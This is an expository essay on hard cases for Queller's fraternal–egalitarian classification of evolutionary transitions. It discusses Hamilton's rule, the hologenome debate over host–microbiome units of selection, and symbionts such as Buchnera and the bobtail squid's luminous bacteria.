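# Hard cases for the fraternal–egalitarian classification of evolutionary transitions

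## The two kinds of transition

Genes are grouped on chromosomes, chromosomes in cells, cells in bodies and, in some insects, bodies in colonies. Biologists call the events that added these layers the major transitions in evolution, after the 1995 book of that name by John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) write that in each transition, individuals that could once replicate independently came to cooperate in a new and more complex form of life. Afterward, the old units reproduce only as parts of the larger whole. Biologists still disagree about which events belong on the list, and Szathmáry and Matthew Herron are among those who have revised it.

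The animal body is one product of such a transition. Its ancestors were single cells, each able to feed and reproduce on its own. An animal's cells all descend from one fertilised egg and carry the same genes, apart from new mutations. Of these cells, only the eggs and sperm leave descendants in the next generation.

By contrast, the eukaryotic cell (the kind with a nucleus, found in animals, plants and fungi) arose when one microbe took in a bacterium. The bacterium's descendants became mitochondria, the small bodies that supply most of the cell's energy. The host and the bacterium were only distantly related. Neither gave up reproducing, and both lineages still pass on their genes.

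In *Cooperators since life began*, his 1997 review of Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's book, David Queller argued that these two events follow different principles. He called the two kinds of transition fraternal and egalitarian, after the slogan of the French Revolution, as Herron recounts in *David Queller on individuality*. Fraternal transitions join units that are alike and related, such as the cells of an animal. Egalitarian transitions join units that are unlike and usually unrelated, as host and mitochondrion were. Liberty, the remaining term in the slogan, applies to organisms that stay independent. *Problems of multi-species organisms* (Queller and Strassmann 2016) explains that the partners in an egalitarian transition need not be equals, but each must keep some reproduction of its own if it is to go on contributing to the alliance.

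### Relatedness and Hamilton's rule

The contrast rests on W. D. Hamilton's theory from the 1960s, which explains how natural selection can favour a cell or an insect that gives up reproduction, even though doing so seems to remove its own genes from the future. A gene can also spread through the relatives its carrier helps. This depends on relatedness, r, which measures how much more likely than chance two individuals are to share an allele (a particular version of a gene). It is 1 for clones, 1/2 for full siblings and 0 for strangers from the same population. Strictly, the value applies gene by gene. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, point out that a cell with a new mutation has a relatedness of zero to its neighbours at that spot in the genome, even if the cells are identical everywhere else.

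Queller, in *Liberté, egalité, fraternité*, a set of lecture slides, writes Hamilton's rule with a separate relatedness on each side:

b × r_b > c × r_c

Here b is the benefit, r_b is the helper's relatedness to those who receive it, c is the cost, and r_c is the helper's relatedness to those who bear it. For a potential helper in a family, b is the number of extra siblings it could raise, and c is the number of offspring it would give up by helping.

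Suppose a helper forgoes four offspring to raise five additional siblings. In a clone, all cells are related by 1, so the comparison is 5 × 1 against 4 × 1. In a family with one mother and one father, the helper is related by 1/2 to both its full siblings and its own offspring, so the comparison is 5 × 1/2 against 4 × 1/2. Relatedness cancels in both cases, so helping spreads if b > c, meaning that it produces even slightly more young than breeding would. If the mother mates with several males and the extra young are half-siblings, related to the helper by 1/4, b must be more than twice c. If the beneficiary belongs to another species, r_b is zero, and no benefit, however large, can make sterility spread through kin selection.

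In ants, bees and wasps, the sex-determination system makes sisters related by 3/4, more than a mother is to her daughters. Many biologists took this to explain why sterile workers evolved so often in these insects. Queller objects that a worker is related to her brothers by only 1/4, so one who rears equal numbers of sisters and brothers is related to them by 1/2 on average, as in an ordinary family. Extra-high relatedness would help, but the rule can be satisfied without it, and cooperation evolved among the cells of animals without it.

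Families start with more conflict than clones, even though both are textbook cases of fraternal transitions and both calculations give b > c. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023) separates the question of whether to help from two others: whether a larva should become a worker rather than a queen, and whether a worker should keep the ability to mate and replace the queen. A larva that becomes a worker lets a sister breed in its place, and so gives up offspring (relatedness 1/2) for nieces and nephews (1/4, or 3/8 in ants, bees and wasps). A worker that replaces the queen loses nothing, because she exchanges siblings for offspring and both are related to her by 1/2. But the queen then gets grandoffspring (1/4) instead of offspring (1/2). In a clone, all these relatedness values are 1, so neither conflict arises.

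### Queller's table

Queller compared the two kinds of transition in a table. The whole table is worth including because most later arguments about the classification are about particular rows.

| | Fraternal | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Identical organelles in a cell; cells in an individual; individuals in a colony | Genes in chromosomes; nucleus and organelles; partners in sex |
| Units | Like, fungible | Unlike, not fungible |
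| Reproductive division of labour | Yes | No |
| Control of conflicts | Kinship | Mutual dependence |
| Initial advantage | Economies of scale | Division of labour |
| Means of increasing complexity | Epigenesis | Symbiosis |
| Greatest hurdle | Initial advantage | Control of conflicts |

The cell is an example of both kinds. The many mitochondria in one cell are alike and share recent ancestors, and Queller counts their association as fraternal. Their union with the nucleus is egalitarian. Queller also allowed that a single alliance can be both. The labels therefore describe relationships between particular parts, and one organism can contain several.

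"Fungible" is a term from commerce for goods that can replace each other, such as banknotes of the same value. The later slides use "exchangeable" instead. A cell that became skin could have become gut if it had received different signals early on, but a nucleus cannot do the work of a mitochondrion.

Reproductive division of labour means that some members reproduce while others give up reproduction to help them. Hamilton's rule explains this row. A sterile skin cell still passes on its genes through the eggs and sperm, which carry copies of them, whereas a sterile mitochondrial lineage would gain nothing from the success of the nucleus and would disappear. The similar phrase lower down, under initial advantage, refers to other kinds of work, such as feeding, defence and energy supply.

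Kinship controls conflict best when the life cycle has a bottleneck, a stage at which the group shrinks to one or a few founders. Queller developed this argument in *Relatedness and the fraternal major transitions* (2000). Suppose a mutation in a growing body helps a cell get into the germ line, the cells that produce eggs and sperm. In that body the mutant benefits by exploiting its neighbours. But each of its offspring starts from a single mutant cell, so every cell in the new body carries the mutation and there are no normal cells left to exploit. The mutant gains an advantage for one generation, but its descendants suffer the harm to the body in every generation afterwards. In Queller's model, such mutants lose unless mutation is frequent and the selfish behaviour comes late in development, when many cells have had the chance to mutate.

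Queller was arguing against the biologist Leo Buss, who had claimed that competition between cell lineages shaped much of animal development. Given a single-cell bottleneck, Queller sees little need for defences against cells that move to a better position or force others to become body tissue. Cells that divide faster are a greater concern because they gain a little at every division, and Queller leaves open the possibility that bodies evolved some policing against them.

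Without kinship to unite them, egalitarian partners depend on each other, and the partnerships that have lasted usually also have rules that limit conflict. Queller and Strassmann cite fair meiosis, the cell division that gives each of two alleles an equal chance of entering an egg or sperm, and the inheritance of mitochondria from only one parent, which keeps rival mitochondrial lineages from meeting in the same cell.

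The initial advantage in a fraternal transition is economies of scale, meaning whatever a group gains from size alone. The green alga *Scenedesmus acutus* lives as single cells in the laboratory, but in water that has held its predator, the water flea *Daphnia*, its daughter cells stay inside the parent's cell wall and form colonies. Tarnita, Taubes and Nowak (2012), in *Evolutionary construction by staying together and coming together*, use this alga to show how modest such a benefit can be. The colonies grow no faster than single cells, and their only advantage is that they sink sooner and so escape being eaten. An egalitarian union can offer more from the outset because each partner has abilities the other lacks.

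Queller uses "epigenesis" to mean the process by which units with the same genes develop into different types by switching on different genes. In a simple case, cells at regular intervals along a filament of cyanobacteria turn into heterocysts, which fix nitrogen while the cells around them continue to photosynthesise. Symbiosis adds complexity by bringing in another lineage with its own working machinery. Queller and Strassmann think this can be by far the fastest way to acquire a new function, provided the conflicts can be controlled.

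That proviso is the greatest obstacle in egalitarian transitions. In fraternal transitions, relatedness prevents much of the conflict, and the difficulty is to explain why a clump of identical cells should do better than the same cells living apart. A model by Tarnita and colleagues quantifies how much better the clump must do. Cells of one type stay attached to their offspring with probability q, while cells of a rival type always separate. If groups of every size produce new cells exactly as fast as the same number of single cells, neither type gains on the other. The type that stays attached can win only if groups of some size produce new cells faster than that. In one version of the model, single cells of both types reproduce at rate 1 and every group, whatever its size, produces new cells at rate a. Staying together is then favored only if a is greater than 2/(1 − q). When q is 1/2,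 the average group has two cells, and a group must produce new cells more than four times as fast as a single cell does.

### Organisms, individuals and shared inheritance

Queller calls the product of a completed transition an organism. His 1997 review, which Herron quotes at length, describes an organism as "a consolidated unit of design, the focal point where lines of adaptation converge", and does not tie it to a fixed level of the biological hierarchy. Queller and Strassmann later defined an organism as a unit whose parts cooperate a great deal and conflict very little. Their earlier survey, *Beyond society* (2009), lists features that many definitions require but they consider inessential, including physical contact between the parts, clonality, development from a single cell and membership in one species. Either kind of transition can produce an organism in this sense.

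An evolutionary individual, which philosophers also call a Darwinian individual, is an entity that varies, reproduces and passes on its differences, so that selection can act on it as a unit. Queller and Strassmann distinguish these conditions, which selection needs in order to operate, from its result, a well-integrated living system. Either can exist without the other. Birch (2012), in *Collective Action in the Fraternal Transitions*, observes that the cells of a body and the workers of an insect colony are still countable and bounded and still do something like reproducing (cells divide, and the workers of most ants can lay eggs that become males). They remain Darwinian individuals in a minimal sense, though neither survives long outside the larger unit. The reverse case, a well-integrated living system that does not reproduce as a unit, is possible wherever two species cooperate closely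 but breed separately.

So for partners of different species, much depends on how they find each other in each generation. In vertical transmission, a partner passes from parent to offspring. Aphids, for example, pass on *Buchnera*, a bacterium that makes amino acids missing from their diet of plant sap, through their eggs. A *Buchnera* cell that harmed the aphid's reproduction would therefore harm its own. In horizontal transmission, a host picks up its partner from the environment or from individuals other than its parents, and the partner can do well while the host does badly. Queller and Strassmann's example is the isopod *Cymothoa exigua*, a crustacean that destroys a fish's tongue and settles in its place. Fish and isopod breed separately, and studies of these isopods in fish farms report tissue damage, anaemia and stunted growth in the hosts, although some biologists have suggested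 that the isopod serves the fish as a replacement tongue.

*Evolutionary Connectionism* makes the same point in its account of how the two kinds of transition proceed. In fraternal transitions, traits evolve that raise relatedness within groups, such as a narrower bottleneck. In egalitarian transitions, traits evolve that cause separate lineages to be inherited together, typically through a change from horizontal to vertical transmission. If that is right, a partnership partway through an egalitarian transition may fit Queller's table poorly only because the transition is unfinished.

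### Stages and routes

Bourke, who writes mainly about fraternal transitions, divides the process into three overlapping stages. In social group formation, separate individuals unite. In social group maintenance, the group holds together despite conflict within it. For example, worker bees eat each other's eggs, so nearly all the colony's males are sons of the queen. In social group transformation, a simple group slowly becomes a complex one with specialised members, and eventually a new individual. Bourke expects this last stage to reinforce itself in insect colonies. Less conflict allows larger colonies, and in a larger colony each worker has a smaller chance of replacing the queen and so less reason to withhold help.

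In *Social Revolution*, a review of the book in which Bourke set out these stages, Birch finds the third stage the most original and the least secure. Groups by definition become individuals at this stage, so its meaning depends on what an individual is. For Bourke, an individual must be a stable, physically discrete entity with interdependent parts, common goals and little internal conflict. Birch replies that this definition suits animals better than plants, which survive the loss of large parts and tolerate a good deal of conflict among the rest. Queller and Strassmann also include physical discreteness among the features they consider inessential.

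The stages don't specify how a group forms. According to Bourke, groups in both of the main fraternal transitions formed by the subsocial route, in which offspring stay with their parent. Daughter cells stuck to the cell that produced them, and young insects remained in their mother's nest. (Jacobus Boomsma is stricter and accepts only groups closed to outside genes as ancestors of a major transition.) Insects can also form groups by the parasocial route, in which adults of the same generation join together, but this seems to have rarely led to advanced colonies.

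### Staying together and coming together

Tarnita and colleagues generalise these routes to every level of life. In staying together, individuals form a larger unit by not separating after reproduction. In coming together, independent individuals form an aggregate. Van Gestel and Tarnita (2017), in *On the origin of biological construction, with a focus on multicellularity*, match these terms to two older ones for cells. Staying together gives a clonal group, which descends from one founder, and coming together gives an aggregative group. Insect families fit "clonal" only loosely, because the offspring stay together and share a mother but are not genetically identical.

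The two operations face different obstacles. A rare mutant that can only aggregate has no partners. Tarnita and colleagues find that if the ability has any disadvantage, it must become common by chance before selection can favour it. A mutant whose daughters stay attached forms its own group, so it can spread from a single cell. In a group that stays together, cheats arise only by mutation, and cooperation survives as long as the mutation rate is below a threshold, about 0.8 per cent of new cells in one worked example. In a group that comes together, cheats can also join from outside, so the cooperators need some further protection, such as a way of recognising kin.

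Tarnita and colleagues conclude from this that coming together can produce a higher-level individual only if staying together eventually replaces it. Their models, which they call preliminary, do not prove so general a claim, but comparative evidence from multicellular life supports it. Howe and colleagues report that complex, obligate multicellularity with several sterile cell types has evolved only in groups that form by cell division.

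"Clonal" and "aggregative" describe how a group assembles, while "fraternal" and "egalitarian" describe what its members are, so the two pairs of terms are not synonyms. Van Gestel and Tarnita note that units which come together may be the same or different. Crossing the two distinctions gives four combinations.

| | Staying together | Coming together |
|---|---|---|
| Kin | Cells of an animal; a termite family under one founding pair | Cells of the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum*; *Polistes* wasps that found a nest with their sisters |
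| Non-kin | Aphid and *Buchnera*; host cell and mitochondria today | Host and bacterium at their first union; a legume and the nitrogen-fixing bacteria it takes up from the soil |

If staying together means that offspring do not leave their parent, a group of non-kin cannot begin that way, because, as van Gestel and Tarnita note, cells that stay together are necessarily similar. Aphids and *Buchnera* count as non-kin that stay together because their ancestors came together once and vertical transmission has kept the lineages together ever since. Tarnita and colleagues describe the origin of the eukaryotic cell in the same way, as different cells coming together and the bacterium's descendants then staying together inside the host. The two distinctions are therefore different but not fully independent. A group founded by staying together will consist of kin, but the members of a group that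 came together may or may not be related.

Slime moulds show how easily the meanings of "fraternal" and "egalitarian" shift. When *Dictyostelium* cells starve, they crawl together from the surrounding soil and build a stalk that holds up a ball of spores, and the stalk cells die. Howe and colleagues give an average relatedness of 0.98 within natural groups. *Dictyostelium* is fraternal by the criteria of likeness, kinship and a sterile caste, yet *Trait heritability in major transitions* mentions aggregative slime moulds as a possible exception among egalitarian transitions, apparently because of how the group forms. *Individuality Through Ecology* uses another criterion, how recently the units shared an ancestor, which also makes the slime mould fraternal.

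Units can also be alike without being related. Unrelated ant queens of one species sometimes found a nest together. They are as fungible as units can be, which makes them fraternal by the second row of Queller's table. But they have no kinship to control their conflicts, so they don't fit the fraternal description in the fourth row. A hard case is one like this, where the rows give different classifications. In an animal body, or in the union of host and mitochondrion, every row gives the same classification, so it hardly matters which one a biologist uses.

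## Hosts and their microbiomes

Most animals carry a microbiome, a community of bacteria and other microbes that live in and on the body. Cows need the microbes in their rumen, the largest chamber of the stomach, to digest grass, and termites need gut microbes to digest wood. A host and its microbes are different, unrelated organisms that both keep reproducing, like the partners in an egalitarian transition. Biologists call a host together with its microbes a holobiont, and some think holobionts evolve as units. If they are right, nearly every animal and plant is the product of an egalitarian transition missing from Queller's table.

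### The hologenome proposal

In 2008, Ilana Zilber-Rosenberg and Eugene Rosenberg argued that natural selection acts on the holobiont, a host together with its microbes, as a whole. They called the combined genes of the host and its microbes the hologenome. *Reconstitution and Transmission of Gut Microbiomes and Their Genes between Generations* lists four principles behind the argument: all animals and plants are holobionts; interactions between host and microbes affect the holobiont's fitness, often for the better; microbiomes pass from one generation to the next; and changes in either the host's genes or the microbes' genes can lead to variation and evolution. Critics have mostly attacked the claim about inheritance.

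A hologenome can change in ways that a nuclear genome cannot. Within one host's lifetime, resident microbes can multiply, new ones can arrive and microbes can exchange genes. In 2015 Seth Bordenstein and Kevin Theis proposed treating a microbe in the microbiome as equivalent to a gene in the nucleus, so that evolution would be a change in the fraction of holobionts carrying a particular microbe or nuclear gene.

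*Holobionts as Units of Selection and a Model of Their Population Dynamics* (Roughgarden, Gilbert and colleagues, 2017) collects evidence that hosts and microbes work as one system. In one experiment, researchers transferred gut bacteria from pregnant women into mice with no microbes of their own. Bacteria from the last third of pregnancy, but not the first, made the mice fatter and resistant to insulin, changes that also occur in pregnant women. Human milk contains sugars that a baby cannot digest but that feed *Bifidobacterium*, one of the main bacteria in the infant gut.

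They also cite evidence of inheritance. In a study of rats, 70 per cent of the bacterial types in mothers turned up in their grown pups. But each of these types can include several strains, so a pup might have picked up a different strain from elsewhere. A study of human mothers avoided this problem by tracking rare DNA variants that identify particular strains, and found at least 72 per cent of the mothers' variants in their newborns. Some lineages of gut bacteria have also stayed with particular great apes for hundreds of thousands of host generations, and split at about the same times as the apes did.

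### How much inheritance is enough

Even at those percentages, few offspring would receive every species in a large community. Suppose a host carries 20 microbial species, and each passes to a given offspring with probability 0.9, independently of the others. An offspring receives 18 of them on average, and the chance that it receives all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. Over ten generations, the probability that a given species is passed on every time is 0.9¹⁰, about 35 per cent. For all 20 species, it is 0.9²⁰⁰, less than one in a billion. A larger community can offset better transmission. With 200 species and a probability of 0.99 for each, only 13 per cent of offspring receive the full set.

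Complete sets would be more common if species were passed on together rather than independently. A young koala, for example, takes in much of its mother's gut community at once by eating a special kind of faeces she produces. If the 20 species were always passed on together, 90 per cent of offspring would receive them all. An offspring can also regain a missing species from its surroundings. This completes the set, but the new microbes descend from another host's microbes or from free-living ones.

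Sex also breaks up a parent's combination of nuclear genes in every generation, and a particular copy of a gene reaches only about half the offspring, yet nobody doubts that animals are evolutionary individuals. Apart from a few selfish elements, though, a nuclear gene can reach the next generation only through its carrier's offspring, and meiosis usually gives each copy an equal chance. Many gut microbes can leave and live in another host, or in soil or water. So the loss of a microbe from some lines matters less than its ability to do well when its host does badly. Hurst (2017), in *Extended genomes*, makes this the main test of whether a holobiont is a useful level of selection, because without direct passage from parent to offspring, the link between the microbe's fitness and the host's weakens.

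### Similar communities without shared descent

Moran and Sloan (2015), in *The Hologenome Concept*, accept that some hosts and symbionts evolve as units, with aphids and *Buchnera* as their clearest example. They object to assuming this from the start about whole microbiomes, because most microbes that associate with animals and plants don't pass from parent to offspring.

Closely related hosts often have similar microbiomes. Moran and Sloan point out that this similarity could arise with or without long inheritance. The microbes may have descended alongside their hosts, splitting into new lineages when the hosts did. Or each host may admit certain microbes from the environment, and related hosts may admit similar ones because they are alike in most respects. Moran and Sloan compare such hosts to showerheads, which have characteristic bacterial communities because they provide an unusual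 habitat, even though showerheads and bacteria have not evolved together.

Roughgarden and colleagues also cite two species of *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish, that kept distinct microbiomes through more than 30 years in the same laboratory. But they allow that the animals' surface tissue may select the microbes. The great ape evidence is harder to explain this way, because it concerns the family trees of bacterial strains as well as which species are present. But it covers only some groups of gut bacteria, and even a perfect match between the trees of host and microbe would not show that either had evolved to benefit the other.

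### Whose benefit?

A host's need for its microbes is weak evidence that the microbes evolved to help it. The vertebrate gut does not develop normally without bacteria. Moran and Sloan compare this to plants that use day length as a signal to flower, because in both cases an organism has come to rely on something that is dependably there. The bacteria need not have changed. Queller and Strassmann add that many benefits to the host could be by-products of the microbes' own metabolism. For example, a bacterium that ferments fibre must release waste, which the host can absorb.

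A microbe gives up nothing to make a by-product, so no conflict arises over it. Conflict arises when a microbe could grow faster by doing less for the host. Queller and Strassmann see little to prevent this in a complex gut community. The community changes rapidly with diet, many of its members spend time outside the host, and the large number of species gives selfish variants many chances to appear. The host could perhaps police its microbes, but they evolve far faster than it does. Even if policing succeeded, it might make the microbes something like captives, and Queller and Strassmann count partners as parts of one organism only if each has evolved to benefit the other.

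They propose studying these communities as ecologists study forests. Researchers who did this with zebrafish started with a model in which chance births, deaths and arrivals determine which microbes live in the gut. The model explained much of the community's membership at every age, although older fish showed some signs of selecting their microbes. Selection on holobionts is therefore not needed to explain a typical list of gut species, though the microbes may still be useful to the fish.

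Angela Douglas and John Werren argued in 2016 that a hologenome can evolve as a unit only if the partners reliably stay together. In their view, particular pairs of host and microbe may do so, but an entire microbiome is unlikely to, because its members range from helpful to harmful and arrive by many routes.

### Changing the claim

Some defenders of the hologenome concept reply that critics have misread them. In *Getting the Hologenome Concept Right* (2016), Theis and colleagues call it a straw man to restrict hologenomes to holobionts that are the primary unit of selection and arose through vertical inheritance and coevolution. They define a hologenome as all the genomes present in a holobiont at a given time. Hologenomes in this sense certainly exist, but their existence does not show whether a transition took place. The concept's originators still claim more, describing the holobiont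 in *The hologenome concept of evolution after 10 years* as "an independent level of selection in evolution".

Roughgarden and colleagues defend that stronger claim by separating several meanings of "unit of selection", following their co-author, the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd. A reproducer makes more entities like itself and passes some of its material to them. An interactor interacts as a unit with its environment, in a way that affects which entities reproduce. Some aphids, for example, carry bacteria that carry a virus, and the three together repel a parasitic wasp that threatens them all. Their survival of the wasp's attack depends on the combination, whether or not its members will reproduce together. Roughgarden and colleagues argue that a holobiont can be an interactor even where its inheritance is poor, and that in many cases it is also a reproducer.

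The distinction is sound, but the interactor it identifies may not be the holobiont. Douglas and Inkpen (2026), in *The holobiont is not a useful model for most host-microbiome interactions*, ask why the interactor should include only the host and its microbes. A honeybee needs flowers to survive, but they are not part of its holobiont. The bee's gut may also contain microbes that have no effect on it, which the usual definition of a holobiont includes. A group that selection acts on as a whole would therefore exclude some of the holobiont and include organisms outside it. Being an interactor would also not be enough for a major transition, which requires a change in how the parts reproduce.

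### Models of community inheritance

Critics had also complained that the hologenome concept had no mathematical model. Roughgarden and colleagues supplied one in which microbes move between hosts, multiply inside them and pass to offspring, and hosts survive or reproduce according to the microbes they carry. In this first version, holobionts differ only in how many copies of the microbial genes they have. The genes themselves don't vary, so the model doesn't address whether a selfish strain would displace a helpful one.

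Roughgarden's *Holobiont Evolution* (2020) presents a later model that compares two forms of inheritance. Under lineal inheritance, young hosts get their microbes from their own parents. Under collective inheritance, all the parents release microbes into a common pool, and each young host draws from it. Selection on holobionts changes the population in both cases, so it does not require strict vertical transmission.

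Suppose half the hosts carry only a helpful strain and half carry only an unhelpful one, and hosts with the helpful strain are twice as likely to survive. Two thirds of the survivors then carry the helpful strain. If every survivor releases the same number of microbes into the pool from which the next generation gets its own, the pool is also two thirds helpful, and so is the average microbiome of that generation. The population has changed even though no host inherited its microbiome from its own parents.

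If helping halves the number of cells the helpful strain releases, the pool goes back to half and half, and the gain disappears. Under lineal inheritance, the same reduction would make no difference as long as each parent released enough cells to colonise its own young, because the unhelpful strain could not get into those offspring. Collective inheritance can therefore spread microbes that help the host with little loss to their own reproduction, but it does much less to align their interests with the host's.

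It also tends to remove the differences between hosts. If each young host takes in 100 cells at random from a pool in which two thirds of the cells are helpful, nearly all hosts will end up with between 57 and 76 per cent helpful cells. Taking in more cells narrows the range and leaves less variation for selection to act on. A small number of founding cells keeps hosts different, for much the same reason that a bottleneck keeps groups different in a fraternal transition.

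In *The role of multilevel selection in host microbiome evolution*, Van Vliet and Doebeli (2019) find that selection among hosts can maintain a microbial trait that helps the host but lowers the microbe's own fitness, though only under two rather strict conditions. Vertical transmission must be stronger than horizontal transmission, because otherwise a host's microbiome stops resembling its parent's too quickly. Host generations must also be short compared with the time microbes take to evolve within a host.

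The timescale condition is hard for long-lived animals to meet. If gut bacteria divide once a day, a selfish strain that grows 1 per cent faster per generation than a helpful one would go from one cell in a million to half the population in less than four years. A human generation lasts about 25 years, so the helpful strain would be rare long before selection among human hosts had much effect. In an insect that breeds after two weeks, the ratio of selfish to helpful cells would grow by only about 15 per cent per host generation, and selection among hosts might offset this growth. The conditions thus favour short-lived hosts that receive most of their microbes from a parent, and a typical mammal with its gut community is a poor candidate.

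### The song, not the singer

The biologist W. Ford Doolittle accepts that most holobionts do not reproduce as units. He proposes that selection acts instead on patterns of interaction, such as a chain of chemical reactions that different microbes carry out in turn. In his theory, "It's the song, not the singer(s)", these patterns are the songs and the microbes that perform them are the singers.

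Suppose microbe A produces waste that feeds B, B feeds C, and C feeds A. If B disappears, its food accumulates, another species that can eat it moves in, and the cycle resumes. The new species does not have to be a close relative of B. Real communities often behave like this. When Burke and colleagues compared the bacteria on different specimens of one seaweed in 2011, the samples were about 15 per cent similar in species but about 70 per cent similar in the functions of their genes.

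On this theory, the patterns vary, for example when a new microbe adds a step, and some spread or persist better than others. A pattern also helps itself recur, since every performance feeds populations of microbes that can perform it again. Doolittle concedes that standard accounts of natural selection would have to be extended to cover this. One option he gives is to broaden the gene's-eye view, in which selection preserves whatever gets copied and bodies are temporary carriers.

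Whether this is selection depends on how much earlier performances contribute to later ones. Fibre in a gut is food for microbes that can ferment it, and such microbes are common. The same chemistry might therefore arise in a new gut even if no earlier gut had contained it, much as similar bacteria colonise new showerheads. Showing selection would require evidence that a variant pattern became more common because its own past performances had increased the supply of suitable microbes.

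Even if the theory succeeds, it doesn't show that the holobiont is the product of a major transition. Only the pattern persists, and it does so because the microbes are replaceable and reproduce independently of any one host. A completed transition would have ended that independence.

### What heritability measures

The heritability of a microbiome usually means how much of the variation in some feature of the microbiome, such as the abundance of one bacterium, is due to genetic differences between hosts. Heritability in this sense does not measure how faithfully microbes pass from parent to offspring. A host gene that makes the gut more acidic could give a bacterium high heritability even if every host acquired that bacterium from the soil.

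The largest study of host genetic effects on the microbiome in wild animals found that they are widespread but weak. Grieneisen and colleagues (2021), in *Gut microbiome heritability is nearly universal but environmentally contingent*, analysed 16,234 samples collected over 14 years from 585 baboons. They found that 97 per cent of the microbiome features they measured were significantly heritable, with an average heritability of 0.068. Heritability was higher in the dry season and in older animals. In humans, identical twins have more similar microbiomes on average than non-identical twins. But Rothschild and colleagues (2018) studied about a thousand people in Israel and found that unrelated people who shared a household also had similar gut communities, and that genetic ancestry had no significant association with the microbiome.

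In animal breeding, the expected response to selection is the heritability multiplied by the difference between the selected parents' average and the population's. If selection favoured baboons with 10 units more of some bacterium than average, and the heritability were 0.068, the next generation's average would rise by about 0.7 units. That response would come from changes in baboon genes, so it would be ordinary host evolution, with the microbiome as one of the host's traits.

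For this reason Douglas and Inkpen reject the suggestion that microbial genes account for "missing heritability", the gap between the high heritability estimates for human traits from twin studies and the lower estimates from DNA surveys. If a person's genes determine which microbes settle in the gut, their effect already counts as the person's genetic variation, and adding the microbes would count it twice. If the microbes come from the surroundings, they belong with diet and other environmental causes. Microbes that parents pass on directly could add another kind of inheritance, but the baboon figures don't measure it.

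### The holobiont in Queller's table

A host and its whole microbiome match the egalitarian column of Queller's table better than these objections might suggest.

| | Egalitarian transition | Host and whole microbiome |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Unlike, not fungible | Unlike, but one microbe can often replace another |
| Reproductive division of labour | No | No |
| Control of conflicts | Mutual dependence | Weak, since many microbes can live elsewhere |
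| Initial advantage | Division of labour | Division of labour |
| Means of increasing complexity | Symbiosis | Symbiosis |
| Greatest hurdle | Control of conflicts | Control of conflicts, mostly not overcome |

A flowering plant and its pollinators would fit the egalitarian column about as well as a holobiont does. They are unlike, both reproduce, each does something the other cannot, and conflict between them is the main obstacle to closer union. Yet nobody thinks they have become an individual. Most of the rows describe what kind of transition has occurred, if one has occurred. Only the row on control of conflicts comes close to testing whether the partners have merged, and the holobiont does badly on that row.

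The definition of a major transition gives a clearer answer, since many gut microbes can still reproduce outside the larger whole. A host with its entire microbiome is therefore a case in which no transition has taken place, rather than a poor example of an egalitarian one. Whether it is an organism is a separate question. Queller and Strassmann, in *What is an organism?*, hold that an organism can lack joint inheritance, but they exclude complex holobionts because the partners cooperate too little and have too much unresolved conflict.

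Roughgarden and colleagues would object that this demands too much. They place holobionts on a continuum that ends in purely vertical transmission, and compare the critics to someone who refuses to call an insect social unless it has sterile workers. They also cite a model in which only about 1 per cent of transmission is vertical at first. In this model, a gene that increases vertical transmission can still spread through the whole population if certain host and microbe genes work especially well together. Today's holobionts might therefore be unfinished transitions.

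That may be true for some partners. But the mechanism depends on particular host genes working well with particular microbial genes, so it would bring in some members of a community and leave out others. In *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, Wilmsen and Kost (2026) likewise classify humans and their microbes differently depending on whether the focus is on microbes that can live independently or on those that cannot, and neither category is a completed transition.

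Bapteste (2014), in *The origins of microbial adaptations*, takes a more favourable view of egalitarian transitions in the microbiome and argues that they support treating some of its elements as new organs. Because the claim covers only some elements, it is compatible with most of the criticism. A host may have merged with one bacterium, depend on a second that it acquires anew each generation, and merely house several hundred more.

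## Symbionts that are reacquired or replaced

Aphids, which inherit *Buchnera* from their mothers, have come about as close as any animal to merging with a bacterium. Bennett and Moran (2015), in *Heritable symbiosis*, date the partnership to about 150 million years ago and find it in almost all 5,000 aphid species. *Buchnera* has lost a large share of its genes and can live only in specialised aphid cells. Aphids that lose it, for example after antibiotic treatment, have few or no offspring, even if their food supplies the amino acids it normally makes.

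So the aphids' need for *Buchnera* now exceeds the original benefit. Selection doesn't remove mutations that harm an aphid only when *Buchnera* is absent as long as *Buchnera* is always there, and they have had 150 million years to spread. Bennett and Moran call this addiction, and hosts can become addicted to harmful microbes too. Mutual dependence, which Queller's table gives as the control on conflict in egalitarian transitions, is therefore poor evidence that each partner still benefits the other.

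Many biologists expect an egalitarian transition to require vertical transmission of this kind. According to the reasoning Wilmsen and Kost give, partners that separate and meet again in each generation form no joint lineage, so selection cannot act on the combination, and the resulting conflicts should hinder full integration. Yet some animals form intimate partnerships anew in every generation.

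### Bacteria from seawater and soil

The bobtail squid *Euprymna scolopes* carries luminous bacteria, *Vibrio fischeri*, in an organ on its underside. Their light hides the squid's silhouette from predators below. The organ has a lens, reflectors and an adjustable aperture, and it does not develop fully without luminous bacteria (Thieme and Nishiguchi 2026, *Lighting the way*). But every squid hatches without *V. fischeri* and has to collect it from seawater, where it makes up less than 0.1 per cent of the bacteria.

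McFall-Ngai and Ruby (2021), in *Getting the Message Out*, trace the process in detail:

1. Within minutes of hatching, cilia (tiny moving hairs) on the light organ begin to beat, and its surface sheds mucus in response to cell-wall fragments from bacteria of any kind.
2. The cilia sweep bacteria into still water above six pores. The mucus is acidic and contains weak antimicrobial substances. Other species gather there too, but *V. fischeri* outcompetes them. In experiments with a few thousand *V. fischeri* cells per millilitre, only 5 to 10 collect on each side of the organ in three hours.
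3. These cells attach to the cilia and switch on genes that protect them from stronger antimicrobials further in. A squid enzyme breaks down chitin in the mucus to release a sugar, and the bacteria swim towards its source, into the pores.
4. Each pore leads to a passage so narrow that the bacteria usually move through it in single file. However many get that far, on average only one enters the crypt at the end, where it multiplies to fill the space.
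5. The passage then narrows further and holds the population in for most of the day.

The bacteria in a crypt are therefore usually a clone. *Transmission, relatedness, and the evolution of cooperative symbionts* (Leeks, dos Santos and West 2019) describes two theories of why inherited symbionts tend to help their hosts more than other symbionts do. Inheritance may align the symbiont's interests with the host's, or it may make the symbionts in one host close relatives, with less reason to compete with each other. The symbionts in a squid's crypt are close relatives even though they aren't inherited. The squid's alliance with *V. fischeri* is egalitarian, but the bacteria in each crypt are usually a clonal group that has passed through a bottleneck, as in a fraternal transition.

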